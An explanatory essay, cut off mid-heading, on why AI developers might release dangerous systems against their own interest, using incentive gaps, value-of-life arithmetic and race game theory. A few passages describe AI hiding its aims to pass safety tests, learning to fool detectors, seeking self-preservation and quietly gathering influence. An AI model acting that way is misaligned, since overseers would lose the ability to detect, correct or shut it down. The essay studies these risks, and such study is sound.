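# Why people may build dangerous AI against their own interest

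## The question: would people build something that could kill them?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their employees say publicly that AI could cause human extinction, which would kill them and their families too. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than one in ten within a decade, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Making AI safer is not impossible*. In September 2026, after another Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger, Derek Thompson asked in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* why people at these companies are building AI if they think it could destroy the world.

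The danger they mostly have in mind is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Some researchers think this could kill everyone. They argue that a system with almost any aim would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, and that people could not stop a system far more capable than they are. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out this reasoning step by step. Others reject it. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction (cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

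### The reassuring argument

Even someone who takes the danger seriously has a plain reason for calm:

1. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too.
2. The developers do not want to die.
3. Therefore they will not deploy a system that they know to be that dangerous.

To deploy a system here means to move it out of testing and into a position where it can affect the world.

Some well-known people have argued briefly that developers wouldn't build dangerous AI, or shouldn't. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", as Chloe Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, gave the same advice about a hypothetical doomsday computer: "don't build one." Unlike them, Joseph Carlsmith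 mentions the danger to the developers themselves in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), although he ends up worried. He points out that everyone involved in making a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to make sure it never gets out. He also describes commercial pressures against unsafe products. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying long before they got used to the crashes. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

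Much of this is right. It is hard to imagine a company releasing a system that everyone there expects to kill them within days. But the conclusion covers only systems that developers *know* to be that dangerous, and Carlsmith is worried about cases where they don't know. Developers will scrap an AI that misbehaves in every test, since it is useless as well as frightening. The danger is a system that works well enough to sell and turns on people later.

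Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* records a dispute between LeCun and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the comments, one reader suggested separating two claims that LeCun's remarks don't distinguish: that there is no threat, and that people will see the threat and stop. Anyone who makes the second claim needs to explain how much warning there will be and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it.

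Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think fear of death is a weak safeguard. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online companion, addresses the reader's objection that the builders would then "die too". They reply that people have often harmed themselves in pursuit of a profitable or glorious project. Max Valier, an Austrian rocketry pioneer, had built a working rocket car, rocket train and rocket plane by 1929. The next year, one of his experimental engines exploded and killed him. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in the cynical explanation that each engineer expects the world to end anyway and may as well get rich first, but they think it is overstated. They put more weight on psychology, such as people getting used to risk and professing beliefs they don't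 quite feel.

Valier's death shows that an able person's wish to live is not always enough to keep them from building something that kills them. One case can't show how often this happens. Valier may have misjudged the engine, or he may have judged the danger about right and thought rocketry worth the risk. His apprentice went on to develop better precautions, which is weak evidence that Valier misjudged it, since precautions are easier to think of after an explosion.

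### Four links between danger and restraint

Fear of death can hold a developer back only if four things are true: the developer believes the danger is substantial; their own restraint would reduce it; the reduction is worth what the developer gives up by holding back; and they act accordingly. Swoboda and colleagues make a partly overlapping point when they observe that the "don't build one" reply rests on two unstated assumptions, that people will recognise a dangerous system and that they will cooperate to keep anyone from building it.

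Suppose Ines runs an AI company with a new model ready for release, and releasing it has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, including her.

She may not believe it. She may never have opened her safety team's memo with the 2 per cent figure, or she may have read it and dismissed it because the launch was going so well. More innocently, she may have read everything and ordered every known test, and the model may have passed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) offers a reason why a dangerous model could pass. It argues that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation, but not yet the power to overcome people, would be rational to hide its aims and pretend to share theirs. Testing can even make matters worse. In *People will try to make ASI*, an online dialogue about artificial superintelligence, the pessimist imagines developers who respond to a danger signal by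 training the model until the signal goes away, which has probably just taught it to fool the detector.

She may instead believe the figure but be able to do little about it. A rival will release a similar model next month whatever she decides, so waiting would lower the danger only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Restraint can look useless even without a rival. Down To Earth reports in *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* that some developers think nobody can learn to make a dangerous system safe without building it first. On that view, a long wait teaches them very little.

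Now suppose Ines has no rival, and holding back would remove the danger completely. It would also finish the company, which she has spent her life on, and she would rather run a 2 per cent risk of death than lose it. Many people would choose differently, but she has not miscalculated.

Finally, suppose Ines has thought it through and wants to wait. She plans to bring it up on Wednesday, but the model goes out on Tuesday as scheduled because nobody has the job of cancelling it.

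If Ines builds the AI because a rival makes her restraint pointless, or because the company is worth more to her than the risk, she is serving her private interest, which is what she stands to gain or lose, including her own death but not other people's losses. Those losses are an externality, a harm from her action that falls on others. She faces a 2 per cent chance of one death. Across about eight billion people, the same 2 per cent risk means 160 million expected deaths. The difference between what is best for her and what is best for everyone is called the incentive gap, and it can lead her to build even when she is thinking clearly.

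The unopened memo and the launch that nobody cancelled are tracking failures, in which Ines acts against her own private interest because of a false belief she had no good reason to hold, or because of inattention, habit or poor organisation. The case of the model that passed every test fits neither description, because her belief was false but reasonable and she lacked a better test.

The memo she waved away is harder to classify, because the launch's success made her dismiss it. Her dismissal was a motivated belief, one that a person holds partly because it is comfortable or profitable. Money motivated the mistake, but it was still a mistake by her own standards if waiting would have served her better. Incentives and tracking are separate explanations, and both can apply to the same person at the same time.

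The premise that developers do not want to die also needs a qualification. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) claims that some utilitarians at AI companies, people who judge an action by the total well-being it produces, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Such people may be willing to die for that goal, so the reassuring argument applies much less to them. The risk they pose depends heavily on how many of them there are and whether any of them decides what gets released.

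Critics sometimes treat the fact that companies keep building AI as a reason to doubt their leaders' warnings. *The Big Whine*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The National Memo, makes this argument about Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who lead three of the large AI companies. It reasons that a fertiliser company that discovered its product was a horrible carcinogen would be expected to stop making it, so something does not add up when these men keep their companies open. That suspicion may be right, but Ines released her model in every version of the story, and an outsider who saw only the release could not tell whether she disbelieved the danger, was caught in a hopeless race or was confused about the timing. The fertiliser comparison also leaves out the case where restraint achieves little. Withdrawing the fertiliser would at least end the harm from that company's product, but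 people at an AI company that stopped building could still be killed by a competitor's AI.

### Death and diffuse harm

All this concerns a shared catastrophe, one that strikes everyone, whether they caused it or held back. Ines, the developer, would lose her whole life, and her loss would be no smaller because everyone else died too. The reassuring argument is sound on this point, so an explanation based on incentives has to show that her restraint would change little, or that she gains enough to set against her life.

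People may knowingly contribute to a gradual loss of human control because the harm is diffuse, so each contributor bears almost none of it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), whose primary author is Katja Grace, gives the example of a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that the AI has poor motives and that humanity is losing power as people slowly hand resources over to systems like it, and cares about this. But using the AI for one contract saves $9,900 and adds almost nothing to the problem, so the client hires it, and so does the next client. This can happen without anyone being deluded or careless. A developer who sells the AI lawyer is in much the same position, but makes more money and contributes more to the harm.

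AI Impacts expects that in a large class of scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that led to it. A 60-year-old executive could help cause a slow extinction and die of natural causes before it was complete. The loss would fall largely on other people, and the first premise of the reassuring argument, that the catastrophe would kill the developers too, would be false for that executive.

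### Telling the two explanations apart

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who sees the bridge ahead starting to lift and offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström focuses on whether the passengers should agree, but the driver is also offering to risk his own life.

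One way to learn why a driver would jump an open drawbridge is to raise his stake by putting his own children in the back seat. If he now waits for the ship to pass, he was probably weighing the danger before and had accepted the risk to his own life. If he still wants to jump, we can keep the stake the same and either tell him the odds or give him a standing instruction to stop when the barrier light comes on. If that stops him, he hadn't noticed he was taking a gamble and never really wanted to.

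The same test applies to developers. If the problem is incentives, developers should behave differently when they personally have more to lose, whereas if it is tracking, better information, rules and routines should change their behaviour even when their personal stake stays the same.

In practice, the results can be hard to interpret. A larger stake also makes people pay more attention, so a driver who slows down for his children may have been inattentive before, and the case of a driver who does not slow down is more informative. A rule that carries a fine also changes the stake, unlike a checklist without a penalty. Better testing can also change the behaviour of a developer whose false belief was reasonable, so such a change does not prove that anyone was careless.

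Anaesthesia is close to a real case of the routine half of the test. From the 1950s, anaesthetists lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades despite extensive research. In the 1980s the profession adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, which Yudkowsky and Soares say cut the death rate by a factor of a hundred. They quote David Hyman and Charles Silver, who think anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that looked excellent by the standards of medicine and had come to see each death as bad luck. That looks like tracking failure across a profession. The evidence is weaker because the anaesthetists' own stake may have changed over the period, and because the lives at risk were their patients', not their own.

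A developer who fears that AI will cause human extinction is already risking their own life, so nobody can give them more to lose by putting their life at stake. Governments and investors can still change what developers stand to lose in money, liability or reputation. But researchers largely can't test how developers respond when the risk to their own lives rises or falls, so they have to look at other occupations.

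## What one developer stands to gain and lose

Whether a developer has acted against her private interest depends on which choice would have served it best. In the simplest case, the developer has no rivals. Suppose Ines, the head of the AI company, is the only person who could release a model of this kind, so the danger disappears if she doesn't release it.

Going ahead serves her private interest if:

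*expected gain to her > chance that the release kills her × value she places on her own life*

The expected gain already allows for the chance that she won't live to enjoy it. The release is good for everyone taken together if:

*expected gain to everyone > chance of catastrophe × value of all the lives it would end*

A shared catastrophe would kill Ines along with everyone else, so the chance of catastrophe is the same in both conditions. One condition can hold without the other because she gets a large share of the gain, while her life is only one of about eight billion at stake. Dividing the second condition by eight billion shows that the release is good for the world if the average person's gain outweighs the risk to them. Someone who got an average share of the gain, and put an average value on her life, would therefore make the same choice for herself as for everyone.

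The gap can also make a developer too cautious. If the model would cure a common cancer but Ines could charge for only a small part of the benefit, she might withhold it even though most people would gladly take a small risk to have it.

### A 1 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk

Economists price small risks of death with the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut. If workers accept $1,320 less in pay for a job that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $13.2 million. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2023 to judge whether safety measures were worth their cost.

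Suppose Ines's shares will be worth $500 million more if she releases the model than if she doesn't, and the release has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Her expected gain is $495 million, because she gets nothing if she dies. If her life is valued at $13.2 million, the risk costs her $132,000, so her expected gain is 3,750 times her expected loss.

At the American figure of $132,000 per person, the same risk to all eight billion people would cost about $1,056 trillion, or roughly nine years of world output. That estimate is too high because most people are poorer than Americans and can give up less money for safety, but even at a tenth of the American figure, the cost would be over $100 trillion.

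Ines is rich, so she would presumably pay more for her own safety than an ordinary worker would. If she would pay a hundred times as much, she would give up $13.2 million to avoid the 1 per cent risk, but she would still release the model.

If the risk rises to 20 per cent, her expected gain falls to $400 million. The risk costs her $2.64 million at the ordinary value of life and $264 million at a hundred times that. By this arithmetic she should release the model either way, and at the ordinary value she should accept a one-in-five chance of death for as little as $3 million. Hardly anyone with a comfortable life would take that offer, so there is something wrong with this way of calculating.

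The value of a statistical life is based on how much money people want for accepting very small risks of death, and it doesn't hold for large ones. A worker who wants $1,320 to face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death will not accept $13.2 million to face certain death, because they wouldn't be alive to use the money. Extra money also benefits a person less the more they already have, whereas a 20 per cent risk of death takes away, on average, a fifth of everything they have to live for.

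When the risk is high, comparing whole lives works better. Suppose the $500 million would make Ines's life 10 per cent better. If she goes ahead and survives, her life is worth 1.1 instead of 1. Going ahead is better for her as long as her chance of survival, multiplied by 1.1, is more than 1, which means a risk of death below about 9 per cent. So she should accept the 1 per cent risk and refuse the 20 per cent one. To accept 20 per cent, she would have to think the money made her life at least a quarter better. That is a lot to expect from money for someone already well off, and doubling her shareholding might barely raise the risk she should accept. Fame or a sense of mission might raise it more.

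*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an online essay by a free-market economist, treats the danger from AI as an externality that markets handle badly. One reader replied that an employee who fears for his life may gain little by quitting, but that a chief executive controls how the company spends its money. The reader questioned whether a chief executive who values survival should keep spending it on more capable systems. For Ines, that is the best move at 1 per cent but not at 20 per cent.

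### When unsafe technology deters its own users

Katja Grace's two examples for AI Impacts both involve risks or harms that look small to the person deciding. In the first, the client saves $9,900 by hiring an AI lawyer with poor motives. Even if this client would pay up to $1 million to stop humanity's slow loss of power altogether, hiring the AI would still make sense unless this one contract made up at least about 1 per cent of the whole problem, and it makes up far less.

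The second example is closer to Ines's position. A person can deploy the largest model so far or try to call the project off. They believe that models above some scale threaten humanity's existence, but they don't know what that scale is, and they think there is a 1 per cent chance that this model has reached it. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. Calling off the project would reduce the risk to that future by at most 1 percentage point, which is worth less to them than a tenth of their career. Since calling it off would damage their career by more than that, they deploy the model.

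This person goes ahead even though they count the loss to humanity, which a calculation of private interest would leave out. The result depends on how much weight they give that loss. Someone who cared a thousand times as much about humanity's future as about their career would call the project off. If the first person faces the same choice with ten successive models, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is almost 10 per cent. Going ahead each time may not be a mistake, since there may be ten gains as well, but someone who would have refused a 10 per cent risk at the start ought to notice that the smaller risks are adding up to nearly that much.

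Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum), is more optimistic that self-interest limits harm. He argues that a technology can hardly make the world much worse if its failures mainly hurt its users. If flying is too dangerous to be worth it, people won't fly, and if they do fly, they are on average better off despite the crashes. The serious cases are accidents that mostly hurt outsiders, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. Even then, he thinks, people have less reason to develop or use a technology the more dangerous it is, and everyone has some reason to make it safer.

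He accepts that people will sometimes use a technology that is bad for the world, but only when several conditions hold at once. Each unit of the technology must offer its user a large benefit at small personal risk while putting outsiders at considerable risk, and the technology's safety must improve slowly. Weapons of mass destruction can meet these conditions because they are so valuable to their owners. He finds it much harder to believe that ordinary AI products spreading gradually through the economy would cause an existential accident. He worries more about technologies that harm outsiders while working as intended.

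At 1 per cent, Ines's model meets the first three conditions. She gains a fortune and her own risk is small, but outsiders would suffer nearly all the deaths. At 20 per cent, Garfinkel's argument works well, because the personal risk is large enough to put her off. Self-interest therefore limits the danger, but one rich person may still accept a risk that is far too high for the world.

Ines's choice also depends on how slowly safety improves. Suppose six more months of work would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If she values her life at a hundred times the ordinary figure, the extra safety is worth about $12 million to her. Getting her $500 million six months late costs her about the same in lost interest, at 5 per cent a year. She might well not wait, although the world would gain far more from the delay than it would lose. With most products she could release now and fix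 faults later, but nobody would be left to fix a fault that caused extinction.

Garfinkel and AI Impacts disagree most about the gradual cases. An AI lawyer that drafted bad contracts would lose customers, so its maker would have good reason to improve it. But an AI lawyer could keep its customers by serving each of them well while slowly gathering money and influence for itself. People's self-interest in fixing a flaw depends on whether it hurts paying customers early enough, and nobody yet knows which flaws will.

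### Growth, ageing and the case for taking the risk

So far, Ines gets only money in return for the danger. Advanced AI might also make everyone richer and help them live longer. If so, her private interest may favour caution much less.

The economist Charles Jones modelled this choice for a whole society in *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom highlights two of Jones's results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The best length of time to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more, and people should tolerate much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

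Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they spend in it. Running the AI for another year raises their spending by 10 per cent, while the added risk is as bad for them as losing 6 per cent of their spending, so it is worth doing. As they grow richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop running the AI when they value a year of life at ten times what they spend in it, because the risk is then as bad as losing 10 per cent of their spending, which cancels the gain.

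How soon that happens depends on how much people benefit from extra money. If each doubling of their spending makes them better off by the same amount, they should run the AI for 40 years. By then they are 55 times richer, but have taken a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling helps only half as much as the last, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. People whose benefits shrink in this way are also more cautious about gambles in general.

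Extra years of life don't lose their value as fast as extra money does. If AI cut a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, someone who cared only about their own survival would accept a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, even without getting any richer.

Bostrom takes this line of thought much further by considering only people who are now alive and asking what would give them the most life. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because the players would be safe if they didn't play. About 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now living will die too unless something changes. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

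In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life and live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it might kill everyone at once, people still live longer on average as long as their chance of survival is more than 40 in 1,400. By that test, a risk of up to about 97 per cent is acceptable.

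That number depends on AI curing ageing, and on people caring about their thousandth year as much as about next year. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same reasoning would put the limit at 33 per cent. People are also impatient, and a discount rate measures how much less they care about something for each year they have to wait for it. Bostrom shows that a positive rate makes it best to launch later, because it reduces the value of distant centuries far more than that of the next few decades.

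People's impatience is hard to measure. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments that puts the average adult's discount rate at about 33 per cent a year, with enormous uncertainty, while models of the whole economy usually use about 5 per cent. The table applies Bostrom's death rates to people with different amounts of time left to live. It gives the highest risk of immediate death that a purely selfish person would accept if the alternative were never having superintelligence.

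| Years of life expected without AI | No impatience | 3 per cent a year | 33 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 7% |
| 20 | 99% | 62% | 13% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% | 23% |

People are more willing to take the risk as they age, because they have less to lose, but less willing if they are impatient. A moderately impatient person of 35 would refuse a 50 per cent risk that an equally impatient person of 65 would accept. The table assumes that the yearly chance of dying doesn't rise with age, which is false, and that life after superintelligence is no better than life now. Bostrom points out that if it were much better, impatience could instead make people more willing to take the risk, because they would want the better life to start soon.

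The table also includes only launching now and never launching, but Ines can usually wait. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and a year of safety work would reduce it to 15 per cent. If she has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying of something else during that year, waiting raises her chance of reaching the long life from 80 per cent to about 83 per cent, so she should wait. If she is old and has a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year, waiting lowers it to about 77 per cent, so she should launch now. If the risk is only 1 per cent today, even the younger Ines has no reason to wait, because eliminating that risk would not make up for a 2.5 per cent chance of dying first.

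Bostrom's fuller models show the same pattern. In them, it is best to launch immediately when the risk is low, unless safety is improving exceptionally fast. At higher risks it is usually best to wait a few years, and never launching is best only when the risk is extremely high and hardly falling. So even a purely selfish developer who believes in all the medical benefits often has a reason to pause, though for a much shorter time than someone who also cared about future generations.

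*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier essay on the same trade-off, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. Suppose a selfish developer would launch at any risk below 40 per cent, and a new technique lowers the risk from 60 per cent to 30 per cent. She now launches instead of waiting, and humanity faces a 30 per cent risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while.

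Bostrom tells readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that other important factors would affect the best timing all things considered. In his reply, *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Many people would share his reaction to a policy that gambled with everyone's life at such odds. But Bostrom's model can describe what a selfish person might want even if it would make a bad policy. If a developer believes that AI will probably cure ageing, the wish to stay alive may be a reason to build it.

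Few people are purely selfish, so family also affects how fast they want superintelligence to be built. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that wanting one's children to have happy lives is a reason to go more slowly, while wanting the same for one's parents is a reason to hurry. Growiec and Prettner point out that a parent who dies an ordinary death leaves children behind, which can be a comfort, whereas extinction kills the children too. In their model, a selfish person's discount rate is the yearly chance of an ordinary death plus the yearly chance of extinction. For a family that replaces each generation with another of the same size, the rate is only the yearly chance of extinction.

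Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is likely will care less about the future, because they may not be there to see it. They will then invest less in everything whose benefits come late, including work to prevent extinction. For someone with a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, a benefit 20 years away is worth about 60 per cent of the same benefit today. Adding a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction reduces that to about 22 per cent.

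The paper makes an exception for when people believe a particular measure would lower the risk of extinction, and that exception covers the most important case for Ines. If she can remove the danger by not releasing the model, believing in the danger gives her more reason to hold back. The paradox better explains why she might neglect a 20-year research programme, particularly if she thinks something else will probably kill everyone first.

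### What self-interested people would pay for safety

A person who would pay $1,320 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death has good reason to pay much more to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. Jones applied this idea to public spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a roughly 0.3 per cent risk of death. Many experts think AI poses at least that much risk over the next decade. Jones finds that self-interest alone can justify spending at least 1 per cent of national output every year on reducing the risk, even if people place no value on future generations.

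Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments already use for road safety, justifies spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, simply for the sake of current citizens. In their view, governments don't need to rely on the argument, made by some philosophers, that extinction should be prevented because of the vast number of people who might live in the future.

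One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year. The British government set up its AI safety taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million. That figure covers one programme in one country and excludes company spending. Total spending would be hard to estimate, because much of companies' safety work also makes their products more useful. But even a hundred times the British figure would fall far short of what Jones recommends.

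The incentive gap can explain this shortfall in private giving without any tracking failure. A citizen who gives $1,000 to AI safety research bears the full cost but lowers their own risk by almost nothing, and nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. A well-informed, selfish person would keep the money and hope that others paid.

Taxes are supposed to get around this problem, and a government that spent too little might be failing to act in its citizens' interests. It might also doubt that the danger is as large as Jones assumes, or that more money would reduce it. The politicians who decide also have their own interests. A minister who spends billions to prevent a disaster in 2040 faces complaints about taxes now and gets little credit later. The shortfall is evidence that something has gone wrong for the public, but not that any particular person has acted against their own interest.

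If Ines could remove a 1 per cent risk to her own life for $50,000, believed this, and never got round to paying, that would more clearly be a tracking failure. Even at the ordinary value of life, removing the risk would be worth $132,000 to her. We can't tell from a total for the whole world whether developers pass up bargains like that.

In theory, an even cheaper solution is for everyone else to pay Ines not to release the AI. She expects to gain about $500 million from the release, so roughly six cents from each person alive would leave her no worse off. In practice, nobody could collect the money, and each person would prefer to let the others pay. People also disagree about which systems are dangerous, and a reward for not releasing dangerous AI would encourage others to threaten to build it.

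### Lawsuits, customers and insurance

Accidents that fall short of killing everyone can also bring a company lawsuits and drive away its customers, which makes caution more profitable. The strength of this incentive depends on who gets hurt and how badly.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer their customers. If one agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, this damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for further safety training. In the model, competition between the agencies generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

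The provider may invest too little in safety, because its work makes every agency's chatbot safer and it can't charge the agencies for the whole benefit. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum standard raises safety, although a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy models frequent, fairly small failures and deliberately leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency can complain to the provider when it notices rude or foolish answers, but it can't notice a hidden danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

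Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers, but only up to the value of what it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the damage it might do. Suppose Ines's company has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage but leaves most people alive. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent the accident, although a precaution costing up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society.

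Ines herself is in a similar position. As a shareholder she can lose the value of her shares, but the victims generally can't take her house to cover the remaining damages. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, one ten times worse would cost her nothing more. A company already close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that a company may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, which would limit its losses further.

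The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no additional reason to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. It can still help indirectly if the precautions developers take to avoid being sued over a trillion-dollar accident also make extinction less likely.

Insurance might make Ines pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. Insurers can charge a dangerous company more, check what it is doing or refuse to cover it. But a company that knows its insurer will pay can also become less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He thinks it can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, where market pressure is weakest, and least with faulty products, where customers already put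 some pressure on companies to be careful.

Trout doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear by itself, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. He proposes that governments require the major AI developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves how careful to be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

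A fair premium would change Ines's mind about the trillion-dollar accident, because it would be at least $10 billion, which is everything her company owns. But an insurer would need to charge that much only if it could pay out the full $1 trillion. An insurer with only $50 billion would have an expected loss of $500 million, and could profitably cover her for little more than that.

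## How rivals change the calculation

When Ines had no rivals, a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone was reason enough for her not to release her model, even for a fortune that would make her life 10 per cent better. Holding back removed the danger. Now suppose a rival company is about to release an equally dangerous model whatever she does, and releasing hers too would add nothing to the danger. She has an 80 per cent chance of surviving either way, but if she survives, she will be richer for having released her model. It is therefore in her interest to release it, and the same would be true at a risk of 50 or 90 per cent.

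People often argue that "someone else will build it anyway". This works only if a developer's own release adds little to the danger. If her model and a rival's each have a separate 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, releasing both raises the total risk to 36 per cent, and the money she would make doesn't make up for that. She should release hers too only if the total stays below about 27 per cent.

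If a developer's rival is a year behind her, holding back gives her and everyone else at least one more year of life, and some time to make the models safer. The rival may also be hurrying only because she is. Each can insist that the other will build dangerous AI anyway, even when both would rather stop.

### Three games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses it to question whether AI is an arms race. Grace describes three games in which two players each decide whether to build something or hold back.

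In the arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10 units. Each cell lists Player 1's result, then Player 2's.

| Arms race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. If the other builds, building too means losing 1 instead of 10. If the other holds back, building means gaining 9 instead of nothing. So both build and each loses 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both to build, because that is the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

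In the suicide race, if anyone builds, everything that both players own is destroyed.

| Suicide race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Building now makes no sense even against a rival who builds, since it adds a further loss of 1 to a loss of 10. Grace compares this to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without any treaty because almost nobody gains from it. People only need to know that it is bad for them.

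Few people think AI is certain to kill everyone, so the last game mixes the other two. If anyone builds it, everything is destroyed with probability *p*. Otherwise, the payoffs are the same as in the arms race.

| Mixed game | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −1 − 10*p*, −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p*, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −10, 9 − 20*p* | 0, 0 |

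Someone who builds alone loses 1 by building, loses another 10 with probability *p*, and gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected gain of 9 − 20*p*. Someone who holds back alone loses 10, either to the machine or to the winner.

If the other player holds back, building is better when 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, so when *p*, the chance of doom, is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, so when *p* is below 0.9. With these payoffs, whatever the other player does, building is best when the chance of doom is below 45 per cent and holding back is best when it is above 90 per cent. In between, each player does best by matching the other, which makes it a coordination game. Grace's example uses a 50 per cent chance, so both players lose 6 if both build, a player who builds alone loses 1, and nobody loses anything if both hold back.

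Grace made these numbers up, and extinction is worse than losing ten times a research budget. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, shows how the result changes with the stakes. It ignores the cost of building and assumes that the loser of the race loses as much as the winner gains. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes 50 per cent. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. Above the threshold, neither player would want to break an agreement to hold back if they were sure the other was keeping it.

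For Ines, death is ten times as bad as the fortune is good, so her threshold is about 9 per cent. It is the same as when she had no rivals, because a rival who is sure to hold back doesn't change her calculation.

In the discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader objected that winning might be worth far more than this, since fast progress could save the person deciding from ageing and death. That would raise the threshold greatly. But Ines would benefit from a cure for ageing even if someone else built the AI, provided the winner shared the cure, so the hope of one is much more a reason to want AI soon than to want to be first.

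### Tan's suicide region

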